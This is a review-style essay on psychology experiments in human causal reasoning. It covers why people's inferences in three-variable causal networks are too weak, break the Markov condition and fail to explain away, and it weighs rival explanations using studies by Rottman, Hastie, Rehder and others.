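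The third experiment removed the difficulty by telling 48 students whether the alternative cause was present. When it was absent, their predictions averaged 62% (the correct answer was 60%). When it was present, they averaged 86% for a weak alternative (correct: 70%) and 92% for a strong one (correct: 90%). When the students were told that its state was unknown, its strength again had no effect, and their predictions were only slightly higher than when it was absent. People can therefore reason with an alternative cause, but they tend to leave it out of a prediction when they aren't sure it is there.

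Neglecting alternative causes can't explain weak diagnostic answers, because it would make those answers stronger. Someone who forgets every other cause should be certain that the known one produced the effect. In the third experiment, students put the probability of the remaining cause at just 75% when the only alternative on the diagram had been ruled out.

Neglect of other causes also doesn't explain much of what happened in the 32-case networks. In the chain, each cause has a strength of .67, because the effect is sometimes high when its cause is low. Neglect would therefore give .67 for inferences down the chain and leave inferences up the chain at .75, but Rottman and Hastie found no systematic difference between the two directions, possibly because their students learned from cases. Cases show how often the effect occurs when the cause is present, and that frequency already includes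 the influence of any other causes.

### The rich get richer

Another rule is that a variable seems more likely the more of the other variables are present. Rehder and Michael Waldmann, who tested the idea with both described and experienced networks in 2017, call this the rich-get-richer principle, and Rottman and Hastie call it monotonicity. In *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, Rehder (2014) reported five experiments in which people often took the presence of one variable as a sign that causally related variables were present too, even when the Markov condition made them independent.

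Suppose people work out the correct odds, then multiply them by 1.5 for each of the other variables that is high and divide them by 1.5 for each that is low. In the 32-case networks, they would give the following answers.

| Network | Question | Correct | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or common cause | X, given Y high and Z low | .75 | .75 |
| Chain or common cause | X, given Y and Z high | .75 | .87 |
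| Chain or common cause | Y, given X high and Z low | .50 | .50 |
| Chain or common cause | Y, given X and Z high | .90 | .95 |
| Common effect | X, given Z low | .50 | .40 |
| Common effect | X, given Z high | .50 | .60 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high and Z low | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Common effect | X, given Y and Z high | .60 | .77 |
| Common effect | Y, given X high and Z low | .50 | .50 |
| Common effect | Y, given X and Z high | .75 | .87 |

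The rule produces a Markov violation of 12 points in the chain and common cause networks. It also makes independent causes seem related and shrinks explaining away from .40 to .23. With a factor of 1.5, it can't reverse explaining away between a low and a high Z, because this kind of adjustment can't change a certainty. But if people were less than certain when Z was low, a somewhat larger factor would reverse it.

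The rule also makes people too sensitive to a second variable when it is informative. When Z changes from low to high, the probability of Y should rise by .40 in the common cause network and .25 in the common effect network, but with the rule it rises by .45 and .37. This is the opposite of the attenuation in the microbe experiment, where a second agreeing feature strengthened people's inferences too little. If people applied the rule on top of a correct calculation, their inferences would be too strong.

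### Mixing the rule with the calculation

The rule does better if it partly replaces the calculation. Suppose a purely associative answer starts at even odds, which double for each other variable that is high and halve for each one that is low. Two high variables then give a probability of .80, one high and one unknown give .67, and one high and one low give .50, whichever way the arrows point. The next table shows the average of this answer and the correct one.

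| Network | Question | Correct | Half calculation, half rule | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or common cause | X, given Y and Z high | .75 | .78 | .78 and .77 |
| Chain or common cause | X, given Y high and Z low | .75 | .63 | .59 and .65 |
| Common effect | X, given Y and Z high | .60 | .70 | .70 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high and Z low | 1.00 | .75 | .69 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high | .71 | .69 | .59 |
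| Common effect | X, given Z high | .50 | .58 | .52 |
| Common effect | X, given Z low | .50 | .42 | .51 |

The doubling and the equal weights are convenient choices that happen to fit these answers, so the match doesn't test the rule. It does show that one simple rule can produce both the Markov violations and the lack of explaining away. Unlike the doubt and random error models, the rule also gives an answer above .60 when both Y and Z are high.

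The mixture can also make answers weaker. For the microbe data, it would lower the correct answers of .83 and .95 to .75 and .88, but only because doubling the odds is a weaker inference than the correct one. If the rule multiplied the odds by 10 instead, the same mixture would make people overconfident. The principle that the rich get richer determines the order of people's answers but not how close they are to 50%.

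The mixture does worst in the bottom three rows, where one variable is unknown. The students' answers there were closer to .50 than it predicts.

### Unknown and conflicting variables

Rottman and Hastie proposed two further rules for answers that are especially close to 50%. Ambiguity aversion pulls an answer towards 50% when the state of a variable is unknown, and conflict aversion does so when the known variables disagree. (Economists use "ambiguity aversion" differently, for a dislike of bets with unknown odds.)

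Adding ambiguity aversion brings the mixture's predictions for the bottom three rows fairly close to the students' averages. If an unknown variable halves an answer's distance from .50, the predictions change from .69, .58 and .42 to .60, .54 and .46, and the students averaged .59, .52 and .51. The predictions for the other four rows don't change, because those rows have no unknown variables.

Conflict aversion is harder to separate from the rich-get-richer principle. In the chain and common cause networks, conflict aversion would lower the answer for a high Y and a low Z from .75 and not change the answer for two high variables, which roughly matches the students' answers. In the common effect network, it would lower the answer for a high Y and a low Z from 1.00, which also matches. But it can't explain why the students answered .70 instead of .60 when Y and Z were both high, since those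 variables agree.

In a 2021 experiment by Rehder and Davis, students who had learned two generative links judged one effect 72.5% likely when the other was absent, 85% likely when it was unknown and 90% likely when it was present. Learning that the other effect was present multiplied the odds by about 1.6, and learning that it was absent divided them by about 2.1. The rich-get-richer principle predicts both the rise and the drop, and conflict aversion could explain why the drop was larger. Ambiguity aversion predicts a noticeably low answer when the other effect was unknown, but 85% is, if anything, slightly above the midpoint of the other two answers in log odds.

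Neither kind of aversion explains some of the weak answers. In the microbe experiment, people's answers about the middle feature were too weak even when they knew both outer features and these agreed.

### Associative answers after careful thought

Rehder (2006), in *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning*, found signs that people would still use these rules if they took their time. Students learned networks about economics, the weather or society, for example that high interest rates cause small trade deficits and low retirement savings. They then compared two economies with high interest rates, one of which was also known to have a small trade deficit, and said which was more likely to have low retirement savings. Students tended to choose the economy with the small deficit, although both were equally likely to have low savings, because once the interest rate is known, the trade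 deficit gives no further information about savings.

In the second experiment, students had to justify their choices aloud on tape, and the errors became slightly more common. In the third, students who gave recorded justifications without a deadline made more errors than students who had 14 seconds to answer. Rehder suggests that the students without a deadline had time to think of other ways the variables might be related, such as a direct link between trade deficits and savings.

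Another possibility is that having to give a reason encourages people to find one. A student who thinks the two economies are equally likely has little to say in support of that answer, but can cite the small deficit as a reason for choosing one. The third experiment also removed the "equally likely" option, which greatly increased the errors, probably because even a slight preference now counted as a full choice. Its results are therefore better evidence of the direction of people's errors than of their size.

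Rehder's 2014 experiments also found that response deadlines and other manipulations known to affect fast, intuitive reasoning did not change the tendency to answer associatively. Rehder concludes that people sometimes give such answers after careful thought. But if careful thinkers reach these answers by imagining extra causal links, they are reasoning from a different causal model rather than using a rule of thumb.

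The tendency also varied widely between people. About a quarter of participants made about 60% of the associative errors, which fits the suggestion that the averages combine two groups of people.

### Several strategies or one theory

*A quantum probability account of individual differences in causal reasoning* (Mistry, Pothos and colleagues, 2018) describes the weighted mixture of four strategies that Rehder fitted to the 2014 data. One strategy is to do the correct calculation. Another is to assume a hidden factor that can disable causal links, much like the shared mechanisms that people may read into a causal story. The other two are simpler rules.

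The associative strategy treats the arrows as correlations without a direction. In a common effect network, this removes explaining away, because if two causes are each merely correlated with Y, learning that one is present doesn't make the other less likely once Y is known. But the strategy doesn't necessarily produce Markov violations. If X is correlated with Y and Y with Z, but X and Z have no association of their own, Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The rich-get-richer principle requires X and Z to have their own association.

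People using the conjunctive strategy judge how likely X, Y and Z are together, instead of how likely X is given Y and Z. In the 32-case common cause network, all three variables are high in 9 cases, and only X and Y are high in 3. They would therefore answer .28 when Z is high and .09 when Z is low, when the correct answer is .75 both times. The difference has the same direction as a Markov violation, but both answers are far too low. The strategy is more plausible for Rehder's comparisons, where people only had to choose the more likely case.

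Rehder also divided the participants into causal and associative reasoners. The correct calculation had an average weight of .59 among the causal reasoners, and the associative strategy had an average weight of .67 among the associative ones. So even the causal reasoners' answers had to be described as a mix of the correct calculation and other strategies.

Mistry and colleagues replace the four strategies with one model based on quantum probability, which uses the rules for calculating probabilities from quantum mechanics but none of the physics. In this model, the order in which people consider events can change their answers, so thinking about Z first can alter how likely X seems. When order matters, the answer people give with Z unknown can also fall outside the range between their answers with Z high and Z low, as the students' average did in the common effect network.

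Mistry and colleagues fitted their model to choices by 315 participants in Rehder's experiments and to probability judgments from experiments by Rehder and Waldmann. They report that it accounts for individual differences and explains the average answers more simply than a mixture of strategies does. The model better explains how people can break the laws of probability than why a particular question would lead them to do so.

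### Explaining answers or redescribing them

A model with enough rules of thumb can fit almost any set of answers. Rehder's mixture has three to five adjustable parameters for each strategy and three more for the weights. Mistry and colleagues call the conjunctive strategy ad hoc, pointing out that theories of other judgments sometimes assume the reverse, that people use conditional probabilities to work out how likely two things are to occur together. They also call the choice of hidden disabler ad hoc.

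Ambiguity aversion and conflict aversion are especially open to this objection. Saying that people dislike conflicting evidence adds little to the observation that their answers are close to 50% when evidence conflicts. The names also don't specify how strong the pull toward 50% should be, or explain why it was strong for an unknown variable in Rottman and Hastie's common effect network but not visible in Rehder and Davis's experiment.

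Rehder wrote in 2025 that a good theory should explain when people make errors as well as why. Neglect of alternative causes meets this standard fairly well. It implies that errors will be greater in prediction than in diagnosis, that weak evidence for an outcome can lower people's estimates, and that telling people an alternative is present will make them take it into account. Experiments have confirmed all three, although the third experiment's explanation, that people ignore a cause when its state is uncertain, came partly from the results of the second.

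The rich-get-richer principle also makes a risky prediction, but its simplest form fails because Markov violations reverse when a cause makes one effect more likely and the other less likely. A defender could say that people associate whichever states the causal links make compatible, so the presence of one effect goes with the absence of the other. That version fits the reversal, but it is nearly the same as the mutation sampler's assumption that people start from states that fit all the causal links.

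Even the revised principle poorly predicts some judgments when people know that the effect of two causes is absent. Cruz and colleagues report that in one group of comparison experiments, participants in this case tended to judge one cause equally likely whether or not the other was present, as a noisy-OR requires. If they had reasoned only by association, they should have judged the cause more likely when the other was present. Whatever rule people use, they do not seem to apply it to every question.

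## Does learning from experience remove the shortfall?

Most early experiments on causal networks described the network to people in words. When Rottman and Hastie ran their 2015 experiments, they knew of only one earlier test of the Markov condition, by Park and Sloman, in which participants had seen how all three variables varied together. In the others, people heard that X causes Y and had to guess how often it does.

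Showing people actual cases should help to separate the rival explanations. If their answers are weak because they don't know the strengths of the causes, or don't believe what they were told, a good sample of cases should bring their answers close to the normative prediction. If they know the strengths but can't work out the answer from them, seeing cases should help much less.

However, seeing cases also lets people answer without calculating. In the 32-case common effect network, someone who remembers the ten people with a high Y and a high Z only has to recall that six of them had a high X. They don't need Bayes' rule or even the arrows. If people improve after seeing cases, they may have lacked the numbers before, or they may have stopped calculating. A failure to improve is more informative, because the shortfall is then hard to blame on a lack of numbers.

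A verbal description may also give too little information to determine the correct answer. Suppose people learn only that X and Z each cause Y, and that each is present half the time. If both causes have a strength of .90 and nothing else produces Y, the probability of X given Y is 1.00 when Z is absent and .52 when Z is present. If both have a strength of .20 and unlisted causes produce Y with probability .30, these probabilities are .59 and .56. A person who explains away by lowering their estimate of X 4 points when Z is present could therefore be exactly right or 44 points short, depending on strengths the description did not give.

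The Markov condition is easier to test with a description, because an irrelevant variable should not change the answer, whatever the causal strengths. The test only requires people to accept that the diagram has no missing arrows. An experiment without stated strengths can therefore reveal Markov violations, but it can't show that an answer of .65 to a simple question is too weak.

### Description, experience or both

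In 2017 Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann compared learning from description with learning from experience in two experiments on explaining away and the Markov condition. Some participants read statements of the causal relations, some saw a sample of cases with the correlations those relations imply, and some had both. People departed further from the normative predictions when the experimenters had described the causal model.

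Rehder and Waldmann call this counterintuitive because both principles follow from the causal model. Someone who has seen only cases could easily learn the correlations without learning which way the causation runs. We would expect that person to reason associatively and do worse than someone who knows the causal directions.

They conclude that a theory of causal reasoning has to combine the normative principles with biases people bring to causal relations, such as the rich-get-richer principle. On this account, a description conveys the network and also prompts people to apply their general beliefs about causes.

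People still made errors when they had data. Derringer and Rottman's compilation covers two of Rehder and Waldmann's conditions, and people in both committed Markov violations and explained away too little. Only the description condition had no data, so people in at least one of the two had seen cases. Even in the better result, people explained away only slightly more than half as much as they should have.

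Several of the rival views can explain why errors might be larger when people learn from a description than from experience. People may read a shared mechanism into a causal story. If they estimate by imagining cases, they may need to imagine more of them when they have no real ones to remember. They may also assume that causes are weak when they aren't told the strengths, which would justify a small amount of explaining away. But assuming weak causes can't explain a larger Markov violation, since there should be no violation even when causes are weak.

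### Cases with and without arrows

Rottman and Hastie's students still made both errors after seeing 32 cases for each network. This doesn't contradict Rehder and Waldmann's results, because the students also saw the arrows, which put all of them in the equivalent of Rehder and Waldmann's combined condition. No group had only a description, so we can't tell whether the cases helped.

In Derringer and Rottman's microbe experiment, people learned from cases with feedback and read nothing about causes. They still made large Markov violations and hardly explained away, and most of their simple inferences were too weak. They may have invented causal stories about the microbes, but nobody had suggested one. Learning from cases alone therefore doesn't reliably remove any of the three errors. Descriptions may make some of them worse, but they don't seem to be the main problem.

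The small sample could explain part of this. Beta inference, in which people rely only on the matching cases and allow for how few there are, can produce a Markov violation of about 5 points with the 32 common cause cases. With 320 cases in the same proportions, the violation would be less than 1 point. But the students' violations were more than double the 5 points, so this kind of caution can't explain most of the error.

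Small samples are a bigger problem for explaining away, because the relevant cases can be very rare. Explaining away should be strongest when causes are rare and strong, but rare causes seldom occur together, so experience provides the least information about it in those situations. If two independent causes are each present 13% of the time, as in one of the microbe sets, they occur together in about one case in 59. A person would need to go through nearly 1,200 cases to see both causes together 20 times.

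Rottman and Hastie also mention a version of their experiment in which the cases were based on more extreme probabilities. People explained away more than in the original version, though still not enough, and they still committed Markov violations. Their answers changed with the probabilities, so they were paying attention to the cases. This makes it unlikely that the students in the original version simply ignored them.

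The question format is a less promising explanation, because Rottman and Hastie's students both learned and answered in numbers of people. The lack of feedback on their answers could matter more.

### What people experience in other tasks

Researchers discovered conservatism in experiments that relied heavily on experience. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, examined 604 experiments on judgment and found that methods changed sharply in the early 1970s. Ward Edwards and his contemporaries mostly gave people physical objects such as chips and dice and asked for many answers, while Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky mostly gave them short written problems.

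| | Experiments reviewed in 1967 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects | 66% | 3% |
| Median answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

Edwards concluded from the older experiments that people give new evidence too little weight, whereas the newer ones suggested that people neglect base rates. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that the change in method is one reason these conclusions conflict, though probably not the only one.

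If they are right, we shouldn't expect experience to remove conservatism, since conservatism was the typical finding in experience-based tasks. But people in an urn task experience only part of the problem. They see the chips come out of the bag, but the experimenter tells them what the bag contains. In causal network terms, they experience the evidence in a particular case but learn the strength of the links from a description. Participants in the 32-case experiments instead learned the links from experience, then read a description of each new person they had to judge.

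The difference between the two methods isn't consistent, either. Kahneman and Tversky's own written problem about decks of cards produced very conservative answers, although nobody had drawn a card.

An older experiment also suggests that the kind of experience matters. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1982), in *Experience and the base-rate fallacy*, found that people used a base rate when they had experienced how it was related to the diagnostic information, but not when they had experienced only the base rate. For example, a doctor who has seen many patients may know how common a disease is without having noticed how often a positive test is false. By this standard, Rottman and Hastie gave their students the right kind of experience, because each case showed all three variables together.

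Research on gambling has produced the most evidence of a difference between learning from description and learning from experience, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. In one kind of experiment, some people read a gamble's possible payoffs and their probabilities, and others learn about them by drawing samples. Lejarraga and Hertwig report a 2018 meta-analysis in which the two groups' choices differed by 18.7 percentage points when one option was risky and the other safe, and by 7 points when both were risky. People who read the probabilities tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, and people who draw samples tend to do the reverse.

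Sampling can produce this pattern without an error of reasoning. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and will then leave it out. But the meta-analysis also found that people who had sampled chose the option with the higher average payoff in their own sample more often than people given a description chose the one with the higher expected value. Their task was easier, because they could average a few payoffs instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities.

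Lejarraga and Hertwig include causal reasoning among the areas with such a gap, citing Rehder and Waldmann. The comparison with gambles has limits, though, because people learning about a gamble only have to keep track of one set of outcomes for each option. A network of three binary variables has eight possible states, and to answer a conditional question people must pick out the matching states from memory before they can start counting.

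### When knowing the numbers gets in the way

People can also learn less from experience when they already have a description of the problem. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people a problem with the same structure as a medical test. In the medical version, a disease affects 15% of people, and the test is right 80% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Out of 100 people, 12 who are sick and 17 who are healthy test positive, so someone with a positive result has a 12/29, or 41%, chance of being sick.

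Participants faced this problem for 200 rounds. In each round they stated their beliefs and then learned the truth, and the screen kept a record of every past outcome. On average, about 58 rounds would have had a positive result, far more relevant cases than Rottman and Hastie's students had for any question. One group knew the 15% and the 80% from the start, and the other had to learn everything from the outcomes.

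The informed group began with an average answer of 64% and ended at 54%. The uninformed group ended at 46%, closer to the correct 41%. The difference between the groups disappears if we leave out the people who began by answering 80%, which is the accuracy of the test.

Esponda and colleagues ran further versions to find out why. When they told informed participants after the first round that their answer was wrong, the final average fell to 43%. In another version, participants could commit to an answer at any time and stop looking at the outcomes. Only half of the informed participants chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of the uninformed ones. When a table summarised the outcomes with the relevant percentages, the final averages were 44% for informed participants and 41% for uninformed ones. Esponda and colleagues conclude that informed participants were too confident in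 their first answer and paid too little attention to the outcomes, and that the two problems mattered about equally.

The description did help on a final problem, for which both groups were told a new base rate and a new accuracy. The group that had known the original numbers all along did better. Its members had apparently learned something about why their first answers were wrong, while the others had mostly learned the right answer to one problem.

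The participants' answers were too extreme rather than too weak, so the experiment is not direct evidence of what causes conservatism. But it offers an explanation of Rehder and Waldmann's result. People who have read how a network works may feel they understand it and look less carefully at the cases. Dong, Huang and Yu registered a follow-up to the experiment in more complex environments in May 2026 (*Pre-Analysis Plan*).

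Esponda and colleagues expect mistakes to last when people are confident in a wrong understanding of the problem. They expect people to correct mistakes more readily when the best answer is merely hard to find, because people then suspect they may be wrong. If weak causal inferences come from doubt about one's own answer, as Enke and Graeber's view implies, feedback on those answers should remove the shortfall fairly quickly. It did in Donnell and Du Charme's training study with urns, although people there may have learned only to use bigger numbers.

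### Links that the data contradict

People can also infer a causal link that the cases they observe rule out. *A Transitivity Heuristic of Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (von Sydow, Meder and Hagmayer, 2009) showed this with chains in which A makes B more likely and B makes C more likely, but A has no overall relation to C. Here is how 16 imaginary microbes could form such a chain.

| Earlier traits | Microbes | Number that develop C |
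|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 4 |
| A only | 2 | 0 |
| B only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | 2 |

Six of the eight microbes with A have B, compared with two of the eight without A. Six of the eight with B develop C, compared with two of the eight without B. Yet C develops in half of the microbes with A and half of those without it, because the data violate the Markov condition. All of the microbes with B but not A develop C, compared with two thirds of those with both A and B. If the condition held, the probability of C given A would be .75 × .75 + .25 × .25, or .625, rather than .5.

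In the experiments, students looked at 40 microbes that varied in size and shade, sorted by whether they produced a certain substance at each of three stages of development. The students rated each relation from −100 to +100, where 0 meant the two traits were independent. A control group saw the same microbes only at the first and third stages. The table shows the average ratings of the relation between A and C. The correct rating was 0, and chaining the two links would give about +25.

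| Experiment | What the chain group could see | Chain group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (62 students) | Never A and C together | +25 | −12 |
| Second (64 students) | All three stages together, removed before the rating | +26 | −10 |
| Third (64 students) | All three stages together, still in view | +17 | −9 |

Students who knew about the middle stage of a causal chain reported a relation between the first and last stages, even though the data available to them showed none. They seem to have inferred it from the two links instead of checking the data. In *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder (2016) conclude from two experiments that such judgments reflect both the chained links and the observed data.

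These students reasoned as if the Markov condition held when the data violated it, whereas Rottman and Hastie's students violated the condition even though it held in their data. The two errors are compatible because the questions were different. To infer C from A when B is unknown, a person can follow the links from A to B to C. To satisfy the Markov condition, a person must disregard A once B is known, which is hard for anyone who thinks that everything along a chain goes together. In both experiments, people inferred a stronger relation between the ends of the chain than the data contained, so neither error is an inference that is too weak.

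Money and repetition reduce the error but don't reliably remove it. Hebbelmann and von Sydow (2014), in *Betting on Transitivity in an Economic Setting*, showed people nearly 200 cases. In each case, a company did or didn't buy another company's stock, rose or fell on a performance index, received a good or bad review, and gained or lost market value. Each event made the next one more likely, but companies that bought stock gained value only 25% of the time, versus 75% for those that didn't.

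Everyone saw the same cases, but some people had instructions to watch the links between neighbouring events, some to watch the overall relation between A and D, and some to do each in turn. At the end, everyone rated the overall relation, for which the data implied −50 and chaining the links implied about +12. They also divided 100 cents (100 points in the second experiment) between the two possible outcomes for a company. In the second experiment, they had also placed bets with feedback throughout. The table shows the average ratings and the average amount bet on the likelier outcome.

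| Relations people watched | Rating, first experiment | Bet, first experiment | Rating, second experiment | Bet, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring links | +36 | 32 | +8 | 44 |
| Both | +5 | 52 | −8 | 53 |
| Overall relation | −28 | 67 | −26 | 79 |

People who watched only the neighbouring links got the direction of the overall relation wrong. The error was smaller in the second experiment, perhaps because of the bets. Hebbelmann and von Sydow also reversed the first link for half the participants there, so a general belief that buying stock is good for a company could no longer inflate the average.

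The bottom row is more relevant to weak inference. These people saw a single relation nearly 200 times, but their average rating was only about half as strong as the data implied. They didn't need to combine clues or reason through a network, and the experimenters had not described a causal link that could mislead them. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 38 and 52, so some people may have seen the relation clearly while others missed it.

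People vary in this way even when no one tells them what to watch. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025) found that people were on average very good at extracting regularities from a limited number of observations. But people given the same data disagreed about which variables predicted the outcome. Some ignored relevant variables, and others used irrelevant ones. In an experiment on causal networks, the first group would weaken the average answer and the second would produce Markov violations.

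### One case a day

Laboratory experience also differs from ordinary experience because the cases follow each other within seconds. In *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, Rottman (2025) used a smartphone app to show people one case a day for 24 days, and compared them with people who saw the cases in rapid succession. Both groups learned about two possible causes that tended to occur together, so they had to work out how much each contributed.

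This requires the same comparison as a test of the Markov condition. Suppose someone keeps a diary of two medicines for 32 days. The first helps them sleep and the second has no effect.

| Medicines taken | Days | Good nights |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 9 |
| First only | 4 | 3 |
| Second only | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 12 | 3 |

A person trying two sleep medicines over 32 days might sleep well on 75% of the days they take the first and 25% of the days they don't, whether or not they also take the second. The second medicine could still seem to work if they ignored the first, because they slept well on 10 of the 16 days with the second and 6 of the 16 without it. These are the counts from the 32-case common cause network, with the first medicine as Y, the second as Z and a good night as X. A person who controls for the first medicine will see that the second is irrelevant, just as Rottman and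 Hastie's students should have seen that Z was irrelevant once they knew Y.

Rottman had reason to expect the slower schedule to be harder. In earlier work, people learned mostly from changes between cases, such as one cause appearing while the others stayed the same. Such a change is easy to notice when the cases are seconds apart, but when they are a day apart, people have to remember the previous day's case.

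In both experiments, people who learned over the longer period controlled for the other cause, but less than they should have, and their learning of simple relations also fell short. The same was true of people who saw the cases in rapid succession. People also undervalued a weak cause when the other cause was strong, as earlier laboratory studies had found.

Rottman's earlier studies with a single cause gave similar results. People learned a real relation accurately from one case a day but, as in the laboratory, they also saw relations that didn't exist. In another study, the effect followed its cause by 0, 3, 9 or 21 hours. Longer delays slowed learning somewhat, but after 16 days people had learned the relation about equally well at every delay. Ambuehl and colleagues likewise report that the qualitative results of single-session studies often hold over days or weeks.

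These studies mostly measured how strong people thought a cause was, not how they would answer a conditional question about a network. They make it unlikely that people learn poorly because of the laboratory's pace, but they can't show whether people who had learned a whole network over several weeks would still make weak inferences about it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

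To find out what experience contributes, researchers would have to vary the description and the cases independently while keeping the probabilities the same. One group would be told nothing about the causes, one would see only the arrows, and one would see the arrows and their strengths. Within each group, some people would see no cases, some would see 32, and some would see 320 in the same proportions. People with neither a description nor cases could be left out because they would have no basis for an answer. Half of those who saw cases would answer from memory, and half would have a table of the counts.

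Every participant would also say how strong they thought each link was and how sure they were of each answer. Researchers could then score the answers against each person's own beliefs as well as the network.

If people fall short only because they don't know the causal strengths, those who see just the arrows should give answers that follow from their own guesses about the strengths, and those who know the strengths should be close to correct even without seeing cases. If people distrust small samples, 320 cases should help much more than 32. If people tend to think that all the variables are related because they see the arrows, they should show larger Markov violations than people who see the same cases without arrows.

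Questions with one clue would best test whether the calculation causes the shortfall. In the common cause network, the probability of a high X given a high Y is the stated strength of .75, so people who know that number have nothing to calculate. If their answers were right for one clue but too weak for two, the problem would be in combining the evidence, and the table of counts should fix it. If they still averaged .70 for one clue with 12 out of 16 printed in front of them, neither missing numbers nor a hard calculation could explain the shortfall. Careless answers or a reluctance to move far from the middle of the scale would be more likely causes.

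## Are weak inferences and the other errors one problem or several?

Some theories explain all three errors with one cause. In the mutation sampler, for example, all three occur because people imagine too few states of the network. Beta inference and conflict aversion also produce both weak answers and Markov violations. The view that doubt moves answers towards the middle explains weak answers, but it does not easily explain the other two errors.

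If the errors share a source, whatever makes one worse should usually make the others worse too. Kolvoort and colleagues tested this with time pressure, which leaves people less time to imagine cases and tends to make them rely more on rules of thumb. Rehder had found no relevant effect of a deadline in 2014, but his task was complicated and the deadline may not have put people under much pressure.

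### Answering against the clock

In the first experiment, 41 students in Amsterdam learned a chain, a common cause network and a common effect network. One was about the weather, one about society and one about the economy. For each network, the students read how the variables were related, saw a diagram, and then studied the 32 cases on eight screens, one for each combination of high and low values. They answered the same 27 questions about each network three times, with a deadline of 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question, so each student made 243 judgments. A shrinking bar showed the time left, and they answered by pushing a joystick towards a point on an arc from 0% to 100%.

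The main analysis covers the 26 students whose average error was no more than 18 points. Shorter deadlines made their answers slightly less accurate, with an average error of 12.6 points at 20 seconds, 13.8 at 9 seconds and 14.5 at 6 seconds. Among answers given under the same deadline, the slower ones were less accurate, especially when the deadline was short.

The students committed Markov violations and hardly explained away. Learning that one cause of a known effect was absent should have raised their estimate for the other cause by 28.6 points, but raised it by only 0.46. Learning that the cause was present should have lowered the estimate by 11.4 points, but raised it by 4.9. Shorter deadlines did not make either error detectably larger.

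Answers were on average 4.9 points closer to 50% than the correct ones. To see whether this depended on time, Kolvoort and colleagues measured the same shift towards 50% on the ambiguous and conflict questions. It averaged 6.4 points with the 6-second deadline and 4.9 with each of the longer ones. Under the two shorter deadlines, slower answers were more conservative.

These results suggested that students became unsure as time ran out and moved their answers to the middle of the scale. Kolvoort, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Testing theories of causal reasoning using response times and deadlines*, had already raised the possibility that weak inferences are guesses that express uncertainty.

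### Adding confidence ratings

The second experiment tested this idea with 37 people online. The networks, questions and deadlines were the same, but after each answer people also moved a cursor along an arc from "not confident at all" to "completely confident". The 18-point limit on average error excluded 20 people, leaving 17.

Kolvoort and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. In the table, "9 against" means the data are 9 times as probable if there is no effect, and "5 for" means they are 5 times as probable if there is one.

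| Error | Deadline, first experiment | Response time, first experiment | Deadline, second experiment | Response time, second experiment | Confidence, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative answers | 9 against | 5 for | 21 against | Over 100 for | Over 100 for |
| Markov violations, chain and common cause | Over 100 against | 23 against | 48 against | 3 against | 5 for |
| Markov violations, common effect | 6 against | 24 against | 10 against | 4 against | 11 against |
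| Failure to explain away | 11 against | Neither | 12 against | Neither | 15 against |

The deadlines don't help distinguish the errors, because the Bayes factors favor no effect of the deadline on any of them, including conservatism. In the first experiment, the rise in conservatism from 4.9 to 6.4 points was statistically significant (p = .012), but the Bayes factor favors no effect, and the second experiment found no significant difference. The case for separate sources therefore depends on response time and confidence.

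Confidence was clearly related to conservatism. When a person's confidence was one standard deviation lower, their answer was about 3.5 points closer to 50%. Confidence had no detectable relation to explaining away, or to Markov violations in the common effect network.

Confidence had some relation to Markov violations in the other two networks, but not in the way a shared source would suggest. When Y was high, people thought X was on average 12.6 points less likely if Z was low than if Z was unknown. This gap was about 4 points wider when confidence was one standard deviation higher. Kolvoort and colleagues give the result little weight because confidence did not affect the other comparisons that test the Markov condition.

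The result is still a problem for one defence of the doubt view, which holds that a low Z makes people less sure of their answer about X and that this doubt pulls the answer down. If so, confident people should show a smaller gap, not a larger one. A larger gap makes sense if the Markov violation has another cause and doubt only reduces it. Suppose someone is inclined to answer .75 when Z is unknown and .63 when it is low. If doubt moves both answers halfway to .50, they become .625 and .565, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6.

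Response time is harder to interpret. In both experiments, slow answers about a cause were closer to 50% when the effect and the other cause were both present. The correct answer there is 60%, and the students tended to answer above that, so the shift could mean they had begun to explain the cause away. But then they should also have raised their answers when the other cause was absent, and they didn't. Kolvoort and colleagues therefore attribute the shift to conservatism.

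People were not assigned to answer slowly, however, and hard questions both take longer and get worse answers. In the second experiment, slower answers had larger errors when people had little confidence and smaller errors when they had a lot. Some slow answers probably came from careful thought and others from being stuck.

### Doubts about the evidence

The confidence ratings came after the answers, so people may have based them on the answers. Someone who has just said 50% may feel they have admitted to not knowing, and someone who has said 90% may report high confidence because the event seems likely. "Completely confident" doesn't specify what the person is confident about. Enke and Graeber avoided some of this ambiguity by asking how certain people were that the best answer was within one point of their own.

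Both experiments also lost many participants. Kolvoort and colleagues chose the 18-point limit before seeing the data, and they note that similar studies have excluded between 29% and 44% of their participants. They also report that the people they excluded seem to have misunderstood the task or ignored the instructions. However, the 2019 poster lists 18 exclusions for the first experiment instead of 15, so either the rule or the count changed. The limit also selects people by accuracy, which is closely related to what the experiments measure. Someone who gets the direction of every answer right but is extremely cautious has an error of nearly 18 points before making any slips, so the most conservative people were among the most likely to be excluded.

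The measure of conservatism excludes answers on the wrong side of 50%, which made up 12.6% of all answers in the first experiment. If the correct answer is 75%, a reply of 52% counts as very conservative, but a reply of 48% is excluded. People may give more answers of both kinds under short deadlines, so the lost accuracy could come partly from confusion about which side of 50% the answer is on, which this measure can't detect.

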